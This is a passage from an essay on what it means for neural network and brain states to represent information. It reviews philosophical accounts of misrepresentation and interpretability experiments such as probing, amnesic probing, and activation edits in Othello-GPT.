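Baker and colleagues sort the uses of "representation" in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy into three levels, which roughly match the earlier distinction between carried, readable and used information. They don't rank the levels, because each suits a different kind of research.

At Level 1, *representations as information*, a state represents anything it carries information about. Machine learning researchers often use the term this way when they call a hidden layer's activity a representation of the input. According to the review, Level 1 does not explain misrepresentation or clearly determine what a state represents. It also implies that causes represent their effects, and it has trouble explaining how we represent imagined scenes, which may not depend on anything in the surroundings.

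Level 2, *representations as usable*, adds that the information must be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format the system could read. This allows a representation to be wrong. For example, people often see faces in electrical outlets. If a face-selective area of the brain responds identically to faces and outlets, its state represents "face or outlet" at Level 1. At Level 2, the response to an outlet is a mistake if the relevant task is to identify other people. But the researcher supplies the task, and Level 2 offers no way to settle disagreements about which task or decoder is right. The state may also have no effect on behaviour.

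Level 3, *representations as used*, requires the state to have a causal role. When a robot hand closes on nothing, investigators can look for the state whose effects would have been appropriate if an object had been there. Causal roles are hard to establish in brains, and Level 3 leaves out states that matter only later, such as a foreign phrase that someone has memorised by sound and will understand only after learning the language. Level 3 also does not settle what a state represents. Biologists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain drives its strike at prey, but they still dispute whether the state there represents "frog food" or "small moving objects".

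### Dretske's learning period

Dretske held that false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. *Semantic information and the network theory of account* (Floridi, 2012) quotes this passage with approval. To allow for false beliefs, Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state acquires its content during a *learning period*, in which it comes to occur only when a given feature is present. After learning, the state keeps that content, so it can occur when the feature is absent and be wrong.

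Suppose a network learns to recognise cows from photographs that include no bison, and later its cow state responds to a bison. On Dretske's proposal this is an error. The standard objection is that a bison would also have triggered the state during training if the network had been shown one, so the state carried the information "cow or bison" all along and its later response is correct. Artiga and Sebastián agree that the original difficulties return within the learning period, and *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* treats this step as the weak point in the most sustained attempt to explain representation in terms of information.

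Dretske's later answer, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), relies on *function*. A fuel gauge has the job of indicating the level in the tank, even when it sticks. Similarly, if learning gives a state the job of indicating cows, the state can fail at it. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that this still does not guarantee that misrepresentation is possible. Function does explain how something can be wrong, but we need a way to tell which job learning assigned. If the training text contained only regular nouns, the bit in the earlier example might have acquired the job of indicating either plurals or a final "s".

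### Usher's comparison of probabilities

Marius Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) tries to manage without functions. It starts from pointwise mutual information and reduces it to comparisons of conditional probabilities. A state s represents a thing z if

p(s|z) > p(s|z′) for every other thing z′

p(z|s) > p(z|s′) for every other state s′

A state that represents dogs may sometimes respond to wolves or fat cats, but dogs trigger it most reliably. A second state may respond to mammals in general, including dogs, but a dog is more likely to be present given the first state than given the second. The first state can represent dogs even if the probability of a dog given that state is less than 1, so it can misrepresent a wolf as a dog.

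Artiga and Sebastián object that some states are wrong more often than they are right. Droneflies are harmless insects that resemble honeybees, which protects them from predators. Suppose a predator's warning state responds to 60% of the bees and 60% of the droneflies it meets, and 60% of these insects are droneflies. Then 60% of the insects that trigger the state are droneflies. Intuitively the state represents bees, but it fails Usher's first condition because bees do not trigger it more often than droneflies do. Artiga and Sebastián also object that killing some bees could change what the state represents. That seems overstated for the first condition, which compares response rates and ignores how common the insects are, although the second condition does depend on this.

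One reply, which Robert Rupert suggested for a similar case, is to accept that the state represents whatever it correlates with best. Artiga and Sebastián answer that this would leave unexplained why the predator avoids a harmless meal. Another reply is that the state represents only "bee-looking thing", but this leads to another problem, which they call *wrong distality*.

Suppose a face can affect the brain's face-selective area only through earlier visual states. The probability that the area responds to a face is then an average of the probabilities that it responds to each of those earlier states. An average can't exceed its largest term, so at least one earlier state triggers the response at least as reliably as the face does. If earlier states count as candidates for what the area represents, the face can never satisfy Usher's first condition. Chris Eliasmith, who defends a similar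 theory, excludes as a candidate anything that a computational description of the system connects to the representing state. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this doesn't rule out candidates outside the system, such as "face-looking thing", and that it wrongly rules out cases where brain states represent other states of the brain or body.

In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher argues that categorisation performance and statistical relations can explain misrepresentation without biological functions. Given the averaging argument, this is hard to accept for distant objects unless something other than the probabilities limits the candidates for what is represented.

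### Skyrms's vector of content

In *Signals* (2010), Brian Skyrms defined the *informational content* of a signal as a list of its pointwise mutual information with each state of the world, rather than as a single number.

An object is equally likely to be in any of four places. A signal occurs equally often when the object is in the first or second place, and never when it is in the third or fourth. The signal's content is then (1, 1, −∞, −∞), because it doubles the probability of the first two places and rules out the others. This vector shows which side each state makes more probable, so it distinguishes the two people in the prism example, which a total in bits does not.

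Skyrms also used these vectors to give signals meanings that can be put as statements. Here the signal means that the object is in the first or second place, the two it doesn't rule out. Birch argues in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that this account, like its predecessors, has trouble accounting for misrepresentation. If the signal occurs even one time in a thousand when the object is in the third place, the third entry becomes finite. The signal then means "first, second or third", which is true on that occasion too.

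Birch's repair is to define a signal's content as the information it would carry at the nearest *separating equilibrium*, a stable outcome of evolution in which each state of the world has its own signal. The actual system only approximates this equilibrium, so a signal can be false when it is sent in a state that doesn't match its content. This works best when a population is clearly close to one such equilibrium. It is less clear what the equivalent of that equilibrium would be for a state inside a single trained network.

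Isaac (2018) tries to explain error by failures of *ergodicity*, the assumption that the frequencies in one long sequence converge to the underlying probabilities. When this assumption fails, the correlations that give a signal its content may differ from the correlations that hold while the signal is being used. This resembles a probe's failure on new data, and it again requires deciding which probabilities fix the content.

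### Shea's task functions

Nicholas Shea explains representation in terms of both correlations and the tasks they serve. On his account, representations are internal entities that stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact in internal processes to carry out a task. When selection or learning has stabilised a behaviour because it tended to succeed, a state represents the condition whose correlation with that state helps explain the success.

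This approach handles the earlier cases well. A predator that avoids bees escapes being stung, while one that avoids droneflies only misses a meal, so the warning state represents bees even if most of its alarms are false. The prism wearer's states got their contents from years of successful reaching, and the glasses made those states wrong. For the nouns, the answer conflicts with the one from conditional mutual information. If training rewarded the network for choosing the right verb, and later layers use the bit to choose between "is" and "are", then the bit's correlation with number explains the network's success, so the bit represents number even though it tracks number only through the final letter.

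Artiga and Sebastián favour adding functions to the account, but suspect that information may then contribute little to it. Shea's supporters can answer that a state that shared no information with bees could not help a predator avoid them.

The frog remains a difficult case. In studies that Baker and colleagues mention, frogs reportedly kept striking when experimenters replaced worms with cardboard cutouts of similar shape and movement. The frog's state may represent small moving objects and be right about the cardboard, or it may represent food and be wrong. Striking at small moving objects succeeded in the past because they were usually food, so that success supports both descriptions.

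In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman objects to tying representation to success. Someone who holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. A map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will serve a driver who stays on the highways. Shea could reply to the first example that past use fixes content, so later misuse doesn't remove it. The second example shows that success on one task is weak evidence of general accuracy.

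### Harding's criteria for language models

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns the three conditions mentioned earlier (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) into tests for language models. In one invented example, a version of BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an internal state can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

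Harding measures the information in a single activation vector by how certain a probe's prediction from it is, whether or not the prediction is true. If a probe put 99% on "verb" and 1% on "noun" when "waltzes" was a noun, only 0.08 bits of uncertainty would remain, but the probe would be wrong. The vector misrepresents the word if later layers, reading it in the usual way, process "waltzes" as though it were a verb. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a similar error in a network that compares pairs of inputs, where part of the network treats two different inputs as the same, which helps to explain why the final answer is wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses misrepresentation as an experimental test. Copying activations from an input that has the property into the model's processing of an input that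 lacks it should make the model more likely to treat the second input as though it had the property.

Yetman argues against the misrepresentation criterion partly from the maps and partly on the grounds that knowledge is a kind of representation and can't be false. The second reason seems weak, since a state that amounts to knowledge today could have occurred in circumstances where it was mistaken. Yetman also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task. A map of Toronto helps to explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, and splitting it into a separate representation for each journey loses that explanation. But defining representation relative to a task also lets Harding say when an activation is wrong without first explaining how language models come to refer to the world.

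These tests still require someone to name the property in advance. Harding notes that one pattern of activations can carry information about several properties, such as the number of each noun and the grammatical structure of the sentence, so an edit aimed at one may alter another. If a noun's ending and number always agreed in the examples, any probe for one would also be a probe for the other, and an edit guided by it could not separate them. Singular nouns that end in "s", such as "bus", can distinguish the two. If the bit indicates "plural" after "the bus" and the model goes on to write "are", the model has used the bit as a sign of number, and the bit was wrong about number even though it matched the spelling.

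## Whether the system uses the information

A model that writes "are" after "the bus" may have used its internal bit for number, or it may have produced the wrong verb without using that bit. A probe reads the bit equally well in both cases. Some researchers have trained networks on tasks where a feature couldn't help, and shown that the information a probe can read may differ greatly from the information the network uses. Others delete or overwrite features inside trained networks and check whether the output changes.

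### Training on the past tense alone

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One training set had about 70,000 sentence pairs, all in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose its answer. A comparison set of the same size mixed the tenses. The researchers then trained probes to read tense from each network's states, using separate sentences in both tenses.

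For one type of network, the probe identified tense with 82.9% accuracy when the network had been trained on mixed tenses and 82.8% when it had been trained on the past tense alone. Guessing gives 50%. The pattern was the same when every subject in the training data was singular (79.5% against 78.8%) and when every object was (76.1% against 75.5%). Most of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on large amounts of text. With random initial vectors, the tense scores fell to 63.8% and 63.1% but were still almost equal.

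The control was imperfect because the rule for sorting sentences by tense agreed with the benchmark's own labels only 89% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task, in which a network had to classify pairs of strings of the letters a and b by whether they began with the same letter. They inserted a c at random into half the strings. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a c, with accuracy well above chance. The injectivity results would lead us to expect this, since nothing in the training penalised a network for keeping information about the c. Networks with fewer units retained less of this information.

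### Deleting grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, directly tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the last layer and measuring how well the model could still predict words. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, deleted the directions it relied on, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then passed the edited states to BERT's word-prediction layer.

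Deleting anything from a state may do damage, so the study also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. In the main experiment, the word to be predicted was visible in the input, so the unedited model was right 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
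| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer are the clearest example of information that a probe can detect but that doesn't help the model predict words. The probe's accuracy was far better than chance, but deleting the information slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have finished using phrase boundaries, so the result applies only to the last layer.

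They also reported that probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of deletion (a rank correlation of 0.085, p = 0.87). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only six properties a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant. Raw accuracy is also misleading for named entities, since always guessing "not a name" is right 86% of the time. If we rank the properties by how much the probe improves on always guessing the most common label, the correlation with the loss of word accuracy rises to 0.77. But this correlation is also hard to trust, because ranking the properties by the number of directions deleted gives exactly the same order as ranking them by loss. For dependency labels, INLP deleted up to 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's states, leaving very little information of any kind.

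In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment for three of the properties. With INLP, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the property in two of the three cases, so those two results gave no evidence that the model used the property. They then tried less destructive methods, including the linear eraser LEACE, which needed to delete only 12 to 45 directions. The table shows word accuracy after each deletion.

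| Property | INLP | Random, same number | LEACE | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Mean projection, a simpler method that deletes one direction per label, gave 79.5%, 65.4% and 86.9%. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the true labels back and retrained the output layer, accuracy returned to about 97% with both gentle methods. After INLP had removed dependency labels, accuracy recovered only to 87%, which suggests that INLP had also removed other information.

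Better evidence therefore supports the original conclusion, though the effects are smaller. Removing dependency labels lowers BERT's accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points, rather than 87. The 12-tag version of part of speech is the easiest of the three properties for a probe to read, but removing it with LEACE lowers accuracy the least. The effect also varies by word class. LEACE cuts accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 88% to 21% and leaves accuracy on verbs unchanged.

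### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Deletion shows that something in the deleted directions mattered. *Overwriting* a feature is a more demanding test, because the experimenter can predict how the output should change. The best-known example uses Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

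Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network was given each game as a list of squares, without a board or the rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02% on test games that included the fourth opening.

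They next trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares at the layer where it did best. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% on an untrained copy of the network, and always answering "empty" would misclassify 47%. The moves determine the board, so if the untrained network gives every game a different internal state, those states also contain all the information about the board. Training made that information easier for a probe of this size to read.

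Linear probes had error rates above 20% even on the trained network, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, from black and white to whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe was right 99.6% of the time with the new labels, compared with 75.0% with the old ones.

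This has the same structure as the earlier puzzle of two bits and a coin toss. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, so working out its colour means comparing two things, which a linear probe can't do. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions, so a state that indicates the turn carries the same number of bits about the board under either one. The probe failed because of how the researchers had labelled the discs. Nanda and colleagues warn more generally against projecting human preconceptions onto a model.

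### Changing a disc inside the network

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues took an unfinished game, chose one square and adjusted the network's states until the probe decoded a different disc there. They let the network finish its computation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If the altered board had nine legal moves, they took the network's nine most probable moves. Each illegal move among them counted as two errors, because it also meant that a legal move was left out.

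Across 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board before the edit and 0.12 after it. In a second set of 1,000 positions, which used boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Remembered sequences of moves can't easily explain this result, since no legal sequence leads to those boards.

Nanda and colleagues obtained the same effect by adding a fixed direction to the state at each layer. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to change a disc's owner reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

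When Li and colleagues edited a single layer, the next layer could restore the original disc, apparently because it still had access to unedited earlier states. They therefore edited several layers in succession. If they had stopped after one layer, they might have concluded that the network didn't use the board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network doesn't simply work out the board and then choose moves from it. Editing the board late in the game still worked, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11, and they therefore suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves.

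Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the probing to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned very similar board features, with up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and they consider this considerably stronger evidence that such models learn the board. It is good evidence that the finding was not peculiar to Othello-GPT. But similarity between models bears on what information their states carry and in what form, so the evidence that models use the information still comes mainly from experiments that edit those states.

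### Matching any network to any algorithm

Both sets of edits used a probe to determine which change to the network's state counts as changing a disc. Causal abstraction is the general version of this method. A researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be running and an *alignment map* that translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. The researcher then swaps a value from one input into the processing of another and checks whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would under the same swap.

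In 2025 Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted alignment map can match any neural network to any algorithm. They also reached 100% success on such swaps in language models with random weights, even though those models couldn't do the task, which was to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to".

One of the assumptions is the familiar one that different inputs must give different internal states. A powerful enough map can then work out the input from the state and label it with whatever values the proposed algorithm would have computed. When the researcher swaps one of those values, the map has to return a state that carries the new combination. This can be any state from which the remaining layers produce the answer the algorithm requires. Every swap then succeeds, but the map, rather than the network, has computed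 the algorithm's values.

Intervention therefore has the same problem as usable information, because the result depends on which class of maps researchers allow. The Othello edits are fairly safe from this objection, since a map that only adds one fixed direction can do little of the network's computation itself. Researchers can also fit the same class of maps to an untrained network. If the swaps work just as well there, the class is too powerful to show anything about training. But a network might use a feature in a form that no linear map captures, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

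### Edits that open a dormant pathway

An edit can also produce the predicted output by a route the network never normally takes. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with a network that has three neurons and takes a number x as input. The first and third neurons copy x, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so the network returns x. The first neuron has no effect on the output.

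With an input of 3 the neurons hold (3, 0, 3), and with an input of 7 they hold (7, 0, 7). Suppose an experimenter takes the direction midway between the first two neurons and replaces the first state's component along it with the second's. This adds 2 to each of those neurons and gives (5, 2, 3). The output is now 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, the same as for an input of 7. Without the edit, the output depends only on the third neuron, because the first is not connected to the output and the second stays at 0. The experimenter could therefore wrongly conclude that the network stores x along this direction and uses it from there.

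Makelov and colleagues found similar effects in language models. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it also covers explanations that most people would find intuitive and desirable. They also argued that the illusions reported in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their edits. The disagreement is mostly about how common the problem is and what to call it. In the three-neuron case, the network does use x, and a conclusion drawn from the edit would be wrong only about where it does so.

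The example also shows why an unnatural state is a warning sign. The second neuron never equals 2 on any real input, so we can't infer how the network normally works from its response to that value. Experimenters can check whether the edited activations fall within the range that real inputs produce, and can edit the parts of a direction separately. In the example, changing either of the first two neurons to its value under the other input leaves the output unchanged, while changing the third makes it 7.

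An edit that doesn't change the output is as inconclusive as a failed probe. If two neurons hold copies of a feature and a later layer takes the larger value, silencing one neuron leaves the output unchanged, even though the network depends on the pair. Baker and colleagues point out that the problem is worse in brains, because stimulation and inactivation often affect whole regions at once.

### Orbits without Newton's law

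Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network would apply what it had learned to a task other than the one it was trained on. They trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. A physicist could make such predictions from Newton's law of gravity. If the network had learned something equivalent, it should have needed only a little further training to apply the law to a related problem, such as finding the force on a planet.

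When the researchers searched for a formula to describe the forces the retrained model predicted, they found expressions that looked nothing like Newton's law and that differed between samples of solar systems. They concluded that the model had learned shortcuts specific to its original task. This is plausible because planets follow regular paths, and a network can continue an ellipse without computing any force.

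The result is still negative, and it depends on how the model was retrained. Retraining is a search for a way to use the model's existing states, and another method or more data might have found one. The experiment does show that accurate prediction of orbits is poor evidence for Newtonian mechanics inside the model.

Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. When they retrained models to output the board, the predicted boards often contained mistakes but allowed the same legal moves as the true boards. Perhaps such a network tracks the board only as far as the next move requires. That would fit the successful edits, because Li and colleagues also judged those by legal moves.

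### The chart on the sunken ship

Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, tried to define knowledge by its effect on action. The test changes the system's surroundings but not its internals. In Flint's example, a computer-driven go-kart approaching a right turn has used its camera to plan a path. The experimenter freezes the world, replaces the right turn with a left turn and lets the kart continue. The kart drives badly, and worse than if it had approached a left turn from the start. The drop in performance measures how far the kart had committed to one particular track.

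A cruder kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course. It does equally well either way, so by this test it had no knowledge of the turn. The same is true of a crude kart that records everything its sensors detect, although its disk may share more information with the track than the planning kart's memory does. The test therefore gives the intuitive answer here, while mutual information does not.

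A test that counts information as knowledge only if some action depends on it fails for a ship that charts a coast and sinks before anyone consults the chart. The ship has no knowledge by this test, even though anyone aboard would have seen an accurate chart taking shape. Baker and colleagues describe a milder case from neuroscience, in which an animal holds something in working memory but never has occasion to act on it. They allow that such a state is in use if it affects the memory system. A chart left in a drawer would still not count as in use, because it affects nothing.

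The natural reply is to require only that the system *would* use the information if the occasion arose. Flint considered a similar reply, that the ship might have survived and its crew might have acted on the chart. In response, Flint described a ship sailing into an unforeseen storm that is certain to destroy it. Its chart still seems to contain knowledge, even though nobody could ever have acted on it.

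This refutes the claim that use must have been likely, but not the dispositional claim. A wine glass is fragile even if it stays packed in foam until someone melts it down, because it would have broken if dropped. In the same way, if the storm had turned away and the crew had needed a harbour, they would have steered by the chart. John Wentworth, commenting on Flint's essay, suggested a model that suits this reading. A medieval smith who can't tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them alike. A note that says which is which gives him the option of treating them differently, whether or not any iron arrives that day.

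We still have to say who the possible users are. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thought that we credit the ship with knowledge because we expect people in the surrounding world to be able to read maps. If any imaginable reader counts, the rock in orbit also has knowledge, because a sufficiently patient physicist could read it. The vacuum cleaner's owner needs a narrower condition, that the machine's own later computation would use the state. We also have to restrict the circumstances, because if "would use" covered arbitrary edits to the machine's activations, every dormant pathway would count.

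An owner could apply this condition by putting a copy of the machine in ordinary situations where a model of human psychology would help it, and checking whether changing the suspected state changes how the machine behaves. A machine that has only stored videos of its owner would fail until someone added a component that could analyse them. The ship's chart passes as long as the crew aboard can read it, regardless of how the weather changes.
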